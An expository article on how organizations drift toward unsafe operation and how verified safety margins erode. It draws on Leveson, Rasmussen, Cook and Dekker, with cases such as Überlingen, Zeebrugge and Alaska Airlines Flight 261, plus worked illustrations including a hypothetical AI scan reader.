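# How organizations drift toward unsafe operation and verified safety margins decay

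## What verification establishes and how its safety margin can shrink

Organizational drift occurs when people gradually change how they run, staff, maintain and supervise a system in service, and those changes bring it closer to an accident. Engineers and social scientists have studied it in chemical plants, aviation and spaceflight. It matters wherever people approve a system after checking it once and then rely on that result for years. An airliner's collision-warning device or a hospital's AI tool can pass every check on the day of approval and later become dangerous because the people and rules around it have changed, even though its hardware and software have not.

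Engineers verify a system by showing, through proof, analysis or testing, that it has a required property. For safety, that property is usually that the system avoids a particular kind of accident with some margin. How much of that margin remains years later depends on what the engineers assumed.

### The basic terms

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, defines a *hazard* as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to an accident when combined with the worst conditions in the system's surroundings. Her example is the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which most commercial aircraft carry. TCAS reads signals from the transponders of nearby planes and tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision threatens. One hazard is that TCAS causes or helps cause two aircraft to come closer than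 the minimum separation. Whether they then collide may depend on things no designer controls, so the definition covers only the part designers can do something about.

A *safety constraint* is a limit on behaviour that must hold to avoid a specified loss. For example, aircraft must keep a minimum separation, and a plant must store a reactive chemical below a maximum temperature. The *safety control structure* consists of the people, organizations and devices that impose such limits, and the orders and feedback that pass between them. For the aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS, it includes the device, the air traffic controllers on the ground and the airline, which trains the pilots. It also includes the co-pilot's radio reports of TCAS instructions to the ground, which the designers relied on because they had no practical way to send the instructions automatically.

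An *operating assumption* is a condition about use, staffing, environment or oversight that a safety claim depends on. One technical assumption behind TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, is that every aircraft has a working transponder, because TCAS cannot display a plane without one. Other assumptions are about conduct. Pilots can suppress the climb-or-descend instructions, and the designers assumed they would do so only during takeoff or on final approach to parallel runways.

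The *operating point* is how people are actually running the system at a given time. The *safety boundary* is the limit beyond which operation can cause an accident, and the *safety margin* is the gap between the operating point and that boundary. The *verified margin* is the gap that engineers showed to exist under stated operating assumptions. A storage tank's margin may be measured in degrees, but an airline or a hospital seldom has a single scale for measuring its margin, so "gap" is partly a figure of speech in those cases.

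### Why safety belongs to the whole system

An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but not its safety. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* defines reliability as the probability that a component's behaviour will satisfy its specification over time and under given conditions. Safety, in Leveson's account, is an emergent property that arises from the way components interact in a particular environment. Whether the valve is safe depends on what flows through it, what it connects to and what happens when it closes, so the same valve may be safe in one plant and dangerous in another.

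She illustrates this with an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. When the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it sounded the alarm and froze the controls, as specified. By coincidence, catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the cooling water had only begun to increase, so its flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

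The fault arose because the computer followed a sensible-sounding rule at a moment when holding everything still was the wrong thing to do. No component had failed, and a more reliable computer would have followed the same instruction.

Reliability still matters. Leveson's recent restatement of her approach, *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, keeps component failures among the things that a safety program must control, alongside unsafe interactions, design errors and poor management. Reliability is also conditional, since its definition contains the words "under given conditions", and a valve tested with cold water may do worse with hot acid. But the conditions for the valve's reliability can fit on a data sheet, while safety depends on the rest of the plant and the people who run it.

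Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies the argument to AI. One of his examples is software that predicts where crime will occur. Its developers can adjust the model's outputs to satisfy a mathematical test of fairness. But if police officers use those outputs within biased practices, their discretion can still produce more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police, and a later model may learn from the resulting data. Testing the model alone would miss this, so Dobbe wants the analysis to include the human operators, the people the system affects and the institutions that govern its use.

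### Verification as a conditional claim

Let S be the system, P the property that engineers want it to have, and A the full set of operating assumptions. Verification establishes that if A holds, then S has P. To conclude that S has P today, somebody also needs to know, from a source outside the proof, that A holds today.

If A stops being true, the conditional statement is still correct, and a reviewer would find no mistake in the proof. But the statement no longer supports any conclusion about the system in use. P might no longer hold, or it might still hold by luck or because the designers left extra margin, so the broken assumption doesn't prove that the system is dangerous.

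TCAS, for example, must protect any two aircraft that approach each other horizontally at up to 1,200 knots and vertically at up to 10,000 feet per minute. These limits assume that a commercial plane flies at no more than 600 knots and climbs or descends at no more than 5,000 feet per minute, so two planes can approach each other at up to twice those rates. If manufacturers introduced a plane that flew at 700 knots, two of them could approach each other at 1,400 knots. The calculations for 1,200 knots would still be correct, but they wouldn't cover that encounter.

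TCAS must also work in traffic of up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or about 24 aircraft within a radius of five nautical miles. The designers recorded that they chose this figure because traffic might reach that density by 1990 and they expected it to go no higher over the following 20 years. These dates make it unusually easy to know when to recheck the assumption, whereas many assumptions about human behaviour have no date attached.

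Test results are conditional in the same way. They also leave some doubt even when nothing has changed, because a test covers only a sample of cases. Anyone who relies on them must assume that real use resembles the test.

An assumption can be false from the beginning. Leveson recounts that the risk estimate for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries was one event in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000. Engineers had believed in a margin that never existed, whereas in drift, later changes use up a real margin. The two problems need different remedies because better analysis before approval can catch a bad estimate but cannot prevent a cut in night-shift staffing three years later.

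In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) says that physical, human and organizational changes can invalidate assumptions during operation. Equipment degrades or goes without maintenance, people's behaviour and priorities shift, and organizations restructure, including the parts responsible for safety. In a later article, she goes further and claims that most accidents result from planned or unplanned changes in the assumptions on which a design's safety rested. She calls this an observation, but accident reports alone could not settle it, because they leave out systems whose assumptions changed without an accident.

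In Leveson's pacemaker case, the safety analysis was for adults, but the device came into use in children. A change of patient is enough to put a device's use outside its safety analysis, even if the device is identical. For instance, an analysis for adults may assume an adult-sized body, and a small child violates that assumption from the day of the implant. The child will not necessarily come to harm, but somebody has to redo the analysis for children.

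Research on a different device illustrates what that second look involves. Medical Xpress (2023) reported on a study of leadless pacemakers, which regulate the heartbeat without the usual thin wires, in young patients. Maully Shah of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, the lead author, concluded that doctors could implant them safely in selected children. Her reservation was that the catheter used to place the device is very large because it was designed for adults. So the study supported use in children, but with the new operating assumption that doctors select the patients.

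Such changes are common enough that regulators plan for them. The US National Academies describe a federal reporting program for detecting medical device problems that become evident only after a product goes on sale. By then, the device may reach far more patients, including children, and clinicians may use it for purposes or in settings that the original evidence did not cover.

### Three ways to lose margin

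Margin can shrink because the operating point moves closer to a fixed limit as people run the system harder, faster or fuller than before. For example, TCAS was designed to handle up to 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. If the people who schedule and direct flights fill the airspace beyond that, they are using an unchanged TCAS under a heavier load than its designers allowed for.

The safety margin can also shrink because the boundary of safe operation moves while the daily routine stays the same. Chemical plants burn off escaping gas in a flare tower, which engineers size for the largest release the plant could produce. If the company later changes the plant in a way that makes a larger release possible, the same tower and routine leave a smaller margin. Leveson adds that new information about a hazard can also invalidate the original sizing, by showing that the boundary was already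 nearer than the engineers thought.

A safety margin can also shrink when a defence that the analysis counted on becomes weaker. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, in airspace handled by a Swiss control center. The safety of the arrangement rested on the assumptions that two controllers would be on duty, that pilots would follow TCAS if it and a controller gave contradictory instructions, and that their airline would have trained them to do so. The center had not followed the two-controller rule at night for some time. The airline's training had long differed from what was assumed, and apparently either nobody had the job of checking it or whoever did was not doing it. On the night of the collision, maintenance work had disabled the sound that warned the controller of a conflict between aircraft, and he did not know it was off.

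Strictly speaking, a weakened defence also brings the boundary closer, since the designers drew the boundary assuming the defence would work. It is still worth treating separately because it is harder to detect. An increase in flights shows up in the traffic figures, but a missing controller makes no visible difference on a quiet night, and people notice the loss only when something goes wrong and nobody is there to catch it.

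### A worked example: a scan reader in a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to pick out the scans that need urgent attention, and that the tool wrongly marks 10 out of every 100 urgent scans as routine. A human reader checks the routine pile and catches 80% of those misses, or 8 scans, so 2 go unnoticed. The regulator approved this arrangement on condition that the hospital misses no more than 3 urgent scans in 100, so the verified margin is 1 scan in 100.

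If *c* is the share of the tool's misses that the reader catches, the number of urgent scans that both of them miss is

missed = 10 × (1 − *c*).

When *c*, the reader's catch rate, is 80%, the result is 2. If it falls to 50%, the result is 5, and the hospital is over the limit. This could happen if managers doubled the number of scans per shift without revisiting the safety analysis. That would be an instance of asynchronous evolution, in which one part of a system changes without the necessary changes in other parts. The tool still misses 10 in 100, so an engineer who tested it again on the original scans would get the original score.

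By the same formula, the hospital breaches the limit when 10 × (1 − *c*) is greater than 3, which happens when the catch rate *c* is below 70%. At exactly 70%, it misses 3 scans and has no margin left. Staying within the limit therefore depends on the operating assumption that the human reader catches at least 70% of what the tool misses. These figures are long-run averages, and any single batch of 100 can turn out better or worse.

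Using the 80% figure also assumes that it holds for the scans the tool missed. Those may be the blurred or unusual ones that people find difficult too, so a reader who catches 80% of urgent findings in general might catch far fewer in these scans. Engineers face the same problem when they install two safety devices and assume they will fail independently. Leveson notes that the blowout preventer on the Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico had redundant units, but a single cause could disable them together.

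The invented hospital could lose its margin even if the reader's performance stayed the same. If the hospital began sending the tool a harder mix of scans, the same software might miss 16 urgent ones in 100 instead of 10. The reader would catch 80% of those, leaving 3.2 missed, which is above the limit of 3. Here the operating point has moved, but the boundary could move too. Suppose the limit of 3 was tolerable only because a follow-up clinic saw every patient within two days, and the clinic then closes. Missing even 2 urgent scans in 100 might now be too many, although the approved limit would still be 3.

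## Rasmussen's model of migration toward the safety boundary

Workplaces change a little all the time, and some changes reduce the safety margin while others add to it. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) argued that the margin usually shrinks over the years, because the pressures on people at work push mostly in that direction.

Jens Rasmussen and his colleagues at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark designed control and safety systems for hazardous process plants. When they compared their results with accident records, they found that they also had to study the operators. They later studied the people who planned the operators' work, then managers, and eventually the law. They often saw that a local safety improvement had little effect because people adapted to it in ways nobody had predicted.

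### Three boundaries and two gradients

Rasmussen pictures a workplace as a space of possible ways to do the job, with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organization fails economically. Beyond the second, the workload is more than people will accept. The third is the safety boundary, which he calls the boundary of functionally acceptable performance. People who cross it can sometimes recover, but if they cannot, an accident may follow.

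Inside the space, people have a good deal of freedom. A job's goal and rules leave open details such as how long to spend on a check or which task to do first. People settle these by trial and error, judging the results by effort, cost, risk of failure and even the pleasure of exploring. They also keep adjusting their methods because local conditions vary from day to day. Rasmussen compares these small variations to Brownian movements, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. On their own, the variations would take the work toward the safety boundary about as often as away from it.

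But two gradients act on them. People learn by experimenting which methods take less effort, and managers normally press steadily to cut costs. The effort gradient pushes the work away from the boundary of unacceptable workload, and the cost gradient pushes it away from economic failure. Together they push it toward the safety boundary, the only one of the three with no gradient pushing work away from it.

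People can follow the effort gradient for reasons other than laziness. A nurse who saves ten minutes on a form may spend them with a patient, and many such savings don't harm safety. The problem is that people get much better information about cost and effort than about safety. They feel a heavy shift the same evening, and managers see an overspend at the end of the month. In the invented hospital with the AI scan reader, everyone would notice a backlog of scans immediately, but nobody would notice a fall in the human reader's catch rate without auditing the routine pile.

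People cannot see the safety boundary directly, so they act on where they believe it is. Rasmussen draws this *perceived boundary* a little inside the real one and calls the gap between them the *error margin*. In the scan-reading example, the real limit was a catch rate of 70%. Suppose the staff believe that anything under 75% is unacceptable. If the reader catches 80%, the safety margin is ten percentage points. Five of those are error margin, which would remain even if the catch rate fell to 75%. If the staff instead believed that 65% was good enough, they could cross the real boundary without knowing it.

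Campaigns for a "safety culture" can create a counter gradient that helps keep the perceived boundary back. Rasmussen thought this struggle would never end, because a campaign works only while it keeps pushing against everyday work pressures.

Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), a blog post on Rasmussen's influence, points out that Rasmussen was describing people who move around in a work space, not the state of a system as a single point. This matters for safety because a large organization contains many such people, and what is safe for one of them depends on what the others are doing.

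### Why Rasmussen calls this migration and not error

Accident reviews often conclude that human error was a determining factor in 70–80% of cases. Rasmussen thought this figure reflected how investigators work more than what causes accidents.

Rasmussen's argument starts with written instructions. The writer usually has a single task in mind, while the worker has several going at once and faces conditions the writer could not foresee. So people practically never follow rules to the letter, and civil servants can disrupt an office if they just "work according to rule". Even in nuclear power stations, where procedures leave little room for choice, researchers have repeatedly found operators modifying their instructions. These changes looked quite rational given the workload and timing.

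If everybody departs from the rules a little every day, an investigator will easily find someone who broke one in the hours before an accident. But the investigator could probably find a broken rule in an uneventful shift too. Even if the violation set off the accident, finding it does not explain why this shift ended differently.

Rasmussen argues that court reports on the chemical disasters at Bhopal and Flixborough, the nuclear accident at Chernobyl and the ferry capsizing at Zeebrugge demonstrate "a systematic migration of organisational behaviour toward accident" under pressure to be cost-effective in a competitive market. He also rejects the idea that large accidents are mostly chance coincidences of several independent failures. His cases are reconstructions of famous disasters, so they can make the process plausible but cannot show how often organizations under the same pressure avoid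 disaster.

Invented figures illustrate why a shared pressure is so different from bad luck. Suppose that three departments each run without a reserve on one day in ten. If those days are independent, all three will lack a reserve on the same day once in 1,000 days. Now suppose that a bad trading year leads each department to run without a reserve on half of its days. Even if the days are still independent, all three will lack a reserve on one day in eight, which is 125 times as often as before. A review of a single department would show only a fivefold increase.

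Once the safety margin has nearly gone, a normal variation in somebody's behaviour can trigger an accident. Rasmussen adds that if an extra safety measure had prevented that particular trigger, another would very likely have set off the accident at some other time. Nobody can test this on a past accident such as Chernobyl, but it is what one would expect when small variations are common and little margin is left.

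Rasmussen therefore wanted researchers to describe the boundaries and gradients that shape people's acts, rather than describe accidents as chains of acts. Physicists did something similar when they studied gases through boundary conditions and gradients instead of following each particle and its collisions. *Advancing a sociotechnical systems approach to workplace safety*, a later assessment of his work, credits him with a theory of migration toward accidents at a time when most engineers thought of their systems as static.

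### Zeebrugge and the departments of a shipping company

In March 1987, the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, flooded and capsized, and 193 people died. Rasmussen's diagram of the accident includes the crew's working patterns, but most of it shows decisions that other people had made earlier and elsewhere. An account based on human error would instead begin with the open doors.

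Several of these decisions affected the ship's stability. The shipyard had added equipment that made the ship heavier, truck companies routinely sent excess loads, and passenger managers allowed too many people on board. Other decisions affected how the crew docked. Operations managers transferred the *Herald* to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, so the docking procedure changed. The managers' standing orders, time pressure and the captain's planning also influenced the crew's routines. The crew came to rely on what Rasmussen calls unsafe heuristics, rules of thumb that get the job done but leave too little protection.

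A passenger manager sees 50 extra people as 50 more fares and about four tonnes, which is very little compared with the weight of a ferry. Whether the ship can carry them safely depends partly on how heavily the trucks are loaded and what the shipyard has installed, and a passenger manager has no everyday reason to ask about either. One department's safety boundary can therefore move because another department has changed its habits. People may not notice that a defence has gone, as with the missing night controller at Überlingen.

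After the capsizing, an analyst could look at all of these decisions together and see how they combined, but no single decision maker had that overview beforehand. Rasmussen concluded that the departments had together created the conditions for the accident while each tried to make its own work cost-effective.

His diagram records what the departments did but not why, so the common motive is partly his interpretation. That motive fits some entries better than others. Excess passengers and hurried departures look like results of commercial pressure, whereas the ferry company may simply have had to accept the design of a harbour berth. But the argument holds even if some entries are not savings, as long as enough people are giving up safety margin for similar reasons without seeing what the others are giving up.

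The same pressures can affect the people who are supposed to enforce the safety boundary. In 1997 Rasmussen mapped conflicts in the shipping industry, using studies of supertanker and ferry accidents, and Rasmussen and Svedung reprinted the map in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (2000). According to the map, competition in the depressed market of the 1980s neutralized the insurers and national administrations that might otherwise have restrained shipowners. The owners also influenced the classification societies, which set technical standards for ships and check that they meet them. Owners and classification societies cooperated and did not keep legislators adequately informed. A ferry company in such an industry could drift some way toward unsafe operation before anyone outside the company objected.

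### Operating points that move under load

Rasmussen later applied the model to hospitals with Richard Cook of the University of Chicago. In *Going solid*, Cook and Rasmussen (2005) treat the whole organization as one operating point that moves continuously within the three boundaries, and they pay more attention than the earlier work did to how far that point can move at once.

A hospital may be safe because it operates well away from the safety boundary. It may also operate close to the boundary for years without an accident if its operating point moves only in small steps. Sudden large movements are dangerous because they can take a hospital from low risk to high risk before anyone has time to respond.

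Cook and Rasmussen take the phrase "going solid" from nuclear power slang. A steam boiler is manageable while it contains both steam and water, but when it fills completely with water, its behaviour changes abruptly and it becomes hazardous. They argue that something similar happens to a hospital when every bed is full. Normally, other units can absorb a surge in patients. A busy intensive care unit, for example, can leave a new patient in the recovery room for a while. Once those other units are full too, an event in one part of the hospital directly affects work in all the others.

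In one large American hospital, a surgical team was finishing a routine operation when a nurse called the recovery room to say that the patient was coming, but the recovery room was full. One of its places held a patient who should have gone straight to intensive care, but the intensive care bed held somebody well enough for an ordinary ward. The ward bed held a man who was ready to go home and was waiting for a relative to collect him. The relative was late, and this was holding up the operating room. The hospital stayed in this state for about five weeks, and senior managers became involved in decisions about individual beds.

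Staff also adapted to the shortage in ways that prolonged it. Cook and Rasmussen describe how practitioners may overstate how ill their patients are to get more nursing help, or claim that an empty bed is still being cleaned. A doctor may keep a patient in intensive care longer than necessary so that the bed comes free just when the doctor's next surgical patient needs it. As with the ferry company's departments, each move makes sense locally, but these moves take beds out of use when the hospital has none to spare.

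Yet hospitals have a reason to tolerate this, because a full hospital spreads its fixed costs over more patients. Cook and Rasmussen say that going solid makes accidents more likely and harder to foresee or recover from, though it does not directly produce them. Their bed example illustrates how the slack disappears, but it does not measure the added risk, and they report no injury to any of the four patients.

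Their other addition to the model is a *marginal boundary*, the limit of what an organization treats as acceptable. Staff who knowingly cross it break a social norm, and those who realize they have crossed it by accident try to get back inside at once. People often call such an episode a near miss. A painful, well-publicized accident usually moves the marginal boundary sharply inward. During a long quiet period, people may cross it deliberately, find that nothing happens and gradually accept the new position as normal, a habit that Cook and Rasmussen call "flirting with the margin". If the hospital then goes solid, a disturbance that the old margin would have absorbed can push it over the real boundary.

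### A random-walk illustration

A small calculation with made-up numbers helps separate the effect of steady pressure from that of day-to-day variation. The mathematics is not Rasmussen's, since he used Brownian motion only as a comparison.

Suppose that a workplace begins with a safety margin of *m* = 10 units. Each month it moves an average of *d* = 0.5 units toward the safety boundary, with random variation that has a standard deviation of *s* = 1 unit. The random variation is typically larger than the drift, so the workplace moves away from the boundary in about 31% of months. A manager who looked at one or two months of figures could reasonably conclude that nothing was wrong.

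Over a longer period, the random movements tend to cancel out while the drift adds up. For a walk of this kind,

mean time to crossing = *m* / *d* = 10 / 0.5 = 20 months.

The standard deviation of the crossing time is √(*m* × *s*² / *d*³), or about 9 months, so identical workplaces would have very different histories. About one in six would cross the boundary within the first year, while about 6% would still be inside it after three years. (These formulas treat the movement as continuous. Someone who checked the position only at the end of each month would record a slightly later crossing on average.)

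Doubling the margin to 20 units doubles the mean time to 40 months, but the workplace still crosses the boundary eventually because the drift has not changed. The added delay might be shorter in practice, because Rasmussen expected people to adapt to a wider margin by using it up.

The result is very different if the net pressure points away from the boundary, even weakly. Let *p* be the average monthly movement away from it. The chance that the workplace ever crosses is then

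chance of ever crossing = e^(−2 × *p* × *m* / *s*²).

With a pull of 0.1 units a month and the original margin of 10, this comes to e^(−2), or 13.5%. A larger margin helps far more here. Doubling it to 20 cuts the chance to about 1.8%, because the workplace must first lose 10 units and then another 10, and each loss has a 13.5% chance. With no net pull, the workplace would still eventually cross the boundary, although the average wait would be infinite.

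The same formulas illustrate Cook and Rasmussen's concern about large movements. If *s* doubles to 2, as it might in a hospital that has gone solid, the mean time to crossing in the drifting workplace is still 20 months, but the chance of a crossing in the first year rises from about 17% to about 41%. In the workplace with the gentle pull toward safety, the chance of ever crossing rises from 13.5% to 61%. The risk there rises because the organization has lost the slack that used to keep its movements small, even though nobody has cut a safety budget or relaxed a rule.

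A real workplace would not follow these formulas closely. The calculation assumes constant drift, however near the boundary is, but people tend to slow down after a fright. It also assumes that the boundary is fixed and that each month's random movement is unrelated to the last. If quiet months make people bolder, the drift depends on past events, which a simple random walk leaves out.

### Simulating the feedback

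System dynamics is a method for studying this kind of feedback. The modeller chooses quantities that build up or run down over time, such as a backlog of work or the staff's confidence, and writes an equation for how fast each one changes in response to the others. A computer then calculates the results step by step. Feedback loops can reinforce a change or counteract it, and a delay in a counteracting loop can let a problem grow for a long time before anyone responds.

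Morrison and Wears (2017), in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, applied the method to a safety system under pressure to improve its performance. In their model, this pressure makes the boundary of acceptable performance drift, which can push the organization into operating close to the margin, at very high risk of a catastrophic failure. The moving boundary resembles Cook and Rasmussen's marginal boundary more than the real safety boundary, which does not shift merely because people have become used to working near it. Morrison and Wears report that, across a variety of scenarios, their model faithfully reproduced the behaviour that Rasmussen and others had described. They ran further experiments to examine risky behaviour and look for ways to make such a system safer.

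A much simpler loop, with imaginary numbers and no connection to their equations, can be worked out by hand. Suppose that the limit an organization tolerates starts 10 units inside the real safety boundary. In each month, staff let the limit creep outward by 3% of the gap that remains. At the same time, reviews of near misses restore a share *r* of whatever the organization has lost since the start. The gap stops changing when the two effects balance:

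remaining gap = 10 × *r* / (*r* + 0.03).

If the reviews restore 9% of the lost gap each month, the gap between the tolerated limit and the real boundary settles at 7.5 units. If they restore only 1%, it settles at 2.5. If a busy week then takes the work 4 units past the tolerated limit, the organization with the stronger reviews stays inside the real boundary and the other crosses it, even though both have the same staff habits and workload.

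Cooke (2001), in *A System Dynamics Analysis of the Westray Mine Disaster*, simulated the relationships that could have led to the fatal explosion at a Canadian mine in 1992. As Cooke and Rohleder (2005) later summarized in *A Conceptual Model of Operational Risk*, the same production system could likewise operate safely or end in disaster, depending on the parameters chosen.

This means an investigator need not assume that a mine that exploded was set up differently from one that did not. A simulation can also show that a verbal theory is coherent. If Rasmussen's pressures had failed to produce any drift in Morrison and Wears's model, his account would have been missing a step. Modellers can also compare remedies that would be irresponsible to try in a working hospital, provided the equations are right.

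But the simulation cannot establish that they are right. Morrison and Wears built the pressures Rasmussen described into their model and then obtained the behaviour that he and others had described. This shows that these pressures are enough to produce drift in the model. It is not independent evidence that they caused the losses at Zeebrugge, and it gives no estimate of how many organizations drift or how quickly. Even a close fit to a single accident would leave some doubt, because a modeller who can adjust several parameters may be able to produce the same outcome in more than one way.

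Cooke made only a modest claim for simulation, which he valued because it can capture a "mental model" of a safety system and get experts to discuss the systemic causes of a disaster. *Modelling and simulation of complex sociotechnical systems*, a review, found seven simulation models for safety in a database search that it did not present as complete. It classed Cooke's Westray model as a case study and a later model by Cooke and Rohleder as theory development. To go further, researchers would need to measure effort, cost and remaining margin in working organizations. Krasnovsky (2026) points out in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* that many of these signals in software operations are shares of a changing whole, so a shift in the figures may reflect a safe trade-off rather than a build-up of risk.

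## Defences that lapse unnoticed and Dekker's account of drift into failure

Part of a hazardous plant's safety margin consists of backups it rarely needs. From the control room, a seized relief valve looks the same as a working one, so the plant can lose that part of its margin without any change in its daily figures.

Designers install several such protections so that the loss of one does not by itself cause an accident. Rasmussen pointed out a basic problem with this approach, known as defence in depth, which is that nothing visible happens when somebody breaches one defence, because the others are still in place. How far one person can safely go then depends on what others have done out of sight, as it did in the ferry company's departments.

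Suppose a chemical tank has a high-level alarm and a relief valve, and different departments maintain them. In a busy month, the instrument technicians postpone the alarm test because the valve would protect the tank anyway. The mechanics postpone the valve overhaul because there is an alarm. Each department is right only if the other has done its work. The tank may now have no protection, but it will keep working normally until the level rises too far.

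Rasmussen expected defences to degenerate systematically wherever the pressure to cut costs dominates. He thought this was why investigators so often conclude that an accident had been waiting to happen. But how long a failed defence goes unnoticed depends largely on how often people check it. A company that tests its alarm every month will soon find out if the alarm has failed.

### What a longer inspection interval does

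Suppose that a protection fails at random at a rate of 1% a month, and that nobody learns of a failure until the next inspection, when a mechanic repairs it. A failure is about equally likely at any point between two inspections, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. If *f* is the monthly failure rate and *T* is the number of months between inspections, then

share of time out of action ≈ *f* × *T* / 2.

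The protection is out of action 0.5% of the time with monthly inspections and 3% of the time with six-monthly inspections. Many managers would accept the increase in exchange for ten fewer inspections a year.

Now suppose that there are two such protections, that they fail independently and that a mechanic inspects both on the same day. At *t* months after an inspection, each has a chance of about *f* × *t* of being out, so the chance that both are out is (*f* × *t*)². Averaged over the whole interval, this gives

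share of time with both out ≈ *f*² × *T*² / 3.

The result is about 0.0033% for monthly inspections and 0.12% for six-monthly ones, 36 times as much. Over a year, the plant has no protection for about 17 minutes with monthly inspections and about ten and a half hours with six-monthly ones, and it looks the same during that time as at any other.

Multiplying 3% by 3% gives 0.09%, which underestimates how often both protections are out, because they are inspected together and each is most likely to be out just before an inspection. If the mechanic inspected them three months apart, each still every six months, both would be out less often, about 0.075% of the time.

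All of this assumes that the two protections fail independently. If one failure in ten disabled both at once, these shared failures alone would leave the plant unprotected 0.3% of the time under six-monthly inspection, more than twice the figure for independent failures.

### Dekker's drift into failure

Rasmussen explained which way the pressures at work push people. In *Why we need new accident models*, Sidney Dekker was more interested in why nobody stops the resulting drift. He defines drift into failure as a slow, incremental movement of a system's operations toward the edge of its safety envelope. Those involved are normal people doing normal work in organizations that look normal. Each decision makes sense to the people making it, given what they know at the time. If nothing bad follows, the new practice becomes the standard from which they take the next step.

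In his 2011 book, *Drift into Failure*, Dekker lists five features of drift. Scarcity and competition put pressure on the organization. Practice changes in small steps, so it never differs much from one day to the next. The outcome is sensitive to starting conditions, so minor early choices can have large effects much later. The technology is unruly, meaning that it behaves in service in ways its designers did not predict. Regulators, review committees and other bodies that are supposed to protect the system contribute to the drift. The earlier article contains all of these features except sensitivity to starting conditions.

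If Dekker is right, incident reports will miss much of the drift. People report what seems abnormal, so they have no reason to report a practice once it has become normal. He argues that in very safe systems, such as Western commercial aviation, accidents follow normal work rather than a run of incidents.

Dekker also criticizes models that picture an accident as a path through holes in successive layers of defence. An investigator can use such a model to locate the holes after a crash, but the model is static and leaves out how the holes grew and why people inside the organization did not see them as holes.

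### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

Dekker's main case is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, an MD-83 that crashed into the Pacific off California on January 31, 2000, killing all 88 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the crash to a screw and nut in the tail.

On this type of airplane, the pilots keep the nose level by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. A motor turns a long screw inside a nut, which raises or lowers the stabilizer's front edge. The nut is made of softer metal than the screw, so the nut wears, and grease slows the wear. On Flight 261, the screw stripped the worn threads out of the nut. The stabilizer then moved far beyond its normal range, and the pilots could not recover from the dive.

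The designers had given the screw and nut two sets of threads and assumed that at least one set would always hold. But according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), both sets carried load throughout every flight and wore in the same way. The second set could protect against a crack in the first but not against wear, and no other part of the airplane could do the nut's job.

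Maintenance was the remaining safeguard. Mechanics were supposed to grease the screw regularly and, less often, to measure the *end play*, the free movement between screw and nut, which increases as the nut wears. A new assembly has an end play of 0.003 to 0.010 inch, and the manufacturer allowed up to 0.040 inch. An FAA certification engineer stated the assumption in testimony quoted in the NTSB's full accident report, *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003): "We presume that those maintenance requirements are complied with."

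### What supported each extension

The accident report gives the dates when the airline changed the two intervals. The airline set some of the intervals in months, and the NTSB converted these to flight hours based on how much the airplanes were flying at the time.

| Date | Greasing interval (flight hours) | End play check interval (flight hours) | Evidence for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | 700 | 5,000 | Original program, with FAA approval |
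| March 1987 | 500 | 5,000 | None given (a shorter interval) |
| July 1988 | 1,000 | 26 months (about 6,400) | Unknown for both |
| February 1991 | 1,200 | 26 months | Unknown |
| December 1994 | 1,600 | 26 months | Unknown |
| April 1996 | 1,600 | 30 months (about 9,550) | Maintenance records of five airplanes |
| July 1996 | 8 months (about 2,550) | 30 months | The manufacturer's new interval of 3,600 hours |

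Dekker describes this as a steady slide, but some of his figures differ from the NTSB's. He says the greasing interval rose to 1,000 hours in 1987, when the airline actually shortened it to 500. The later increases, of 100%, 20%, 33% and about 59%, were also not especially small.

The size of the drift depends on the starting point. Dekker starts at 300 hours, because a 1964 Douglas engineering document specified greasing every 300 to 350 hours. The final interval was more than eight times that figure, but less than four times the 700 hours the airline itself used in 1985. The 1964 figure never appeared in the manufacturer's maintenance planning documents, which specified 600 to 900 hours, so anyone who consulted those would have thought 700 hours ordinary. This illustrates well what Dekker means by sensitivity to starting conditions, though the example is not his.

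The NTSB could not determine what evidence, if any, the airline had presented for extending the greasing interval in 1988, 1991 and 1994. It also could not find out what had supported the longer interval between end play checks in 1988, which would have needed FAA approval.

In July 1996 the airline had support for its greasing interval of 2,550 hours, because the manufacturer had just lengthened its own recommended interval to 3,600. The airline's figure looked cautious by comparison, and the FAA's principal inspector for the airline accepted it. But the working groups that produced the 3,600-hour figure had extended a whole package of tasks together, without analysing each one. They had not considered the earlier recommendation of 600 to 900 hours, and the design engineers did not know about the change. The FAA official who chaired the review testified that reliability data from the airlines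 and the manufacturer supported the longer interval.

For the end play check, the airline studied five airplanes out of a fleet of just over 40. Its staff reviewed every unusual defect that mechanics had written up during the *C check*, the major periodic inspection that included the end play check. The review identified two other greasing tasks, on the wing doors and the elevator hinges, that needed shorter intervals. But mechanics did not have to record an end play reading that was within limits, so a nut could wear from 0.010 to 0.038 inch without appearing among the defects. The NTSB concluded that the airline and the FAA had apparently treated the lack of significant maintenance history for the part as enough reason to inspect it less often.

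Some assemblies elsewhere had worn faster than the manufacturer expected, which was about 0.001 inch per 1,000 flight hours. In 1967 it knew of six on the DC-9, the MD-80's predecessor, that had worn five to eight times as fast as expected, and it changed how it made the screws. In 1984 it reported three more that operators had replaced after less than 6,000 hours. It thought poor greasing was the most likely cause, because two of them contained only dry, old grease. Another badly worn nut turned up in 1990, and the manufacturer then surveyed the airlines.

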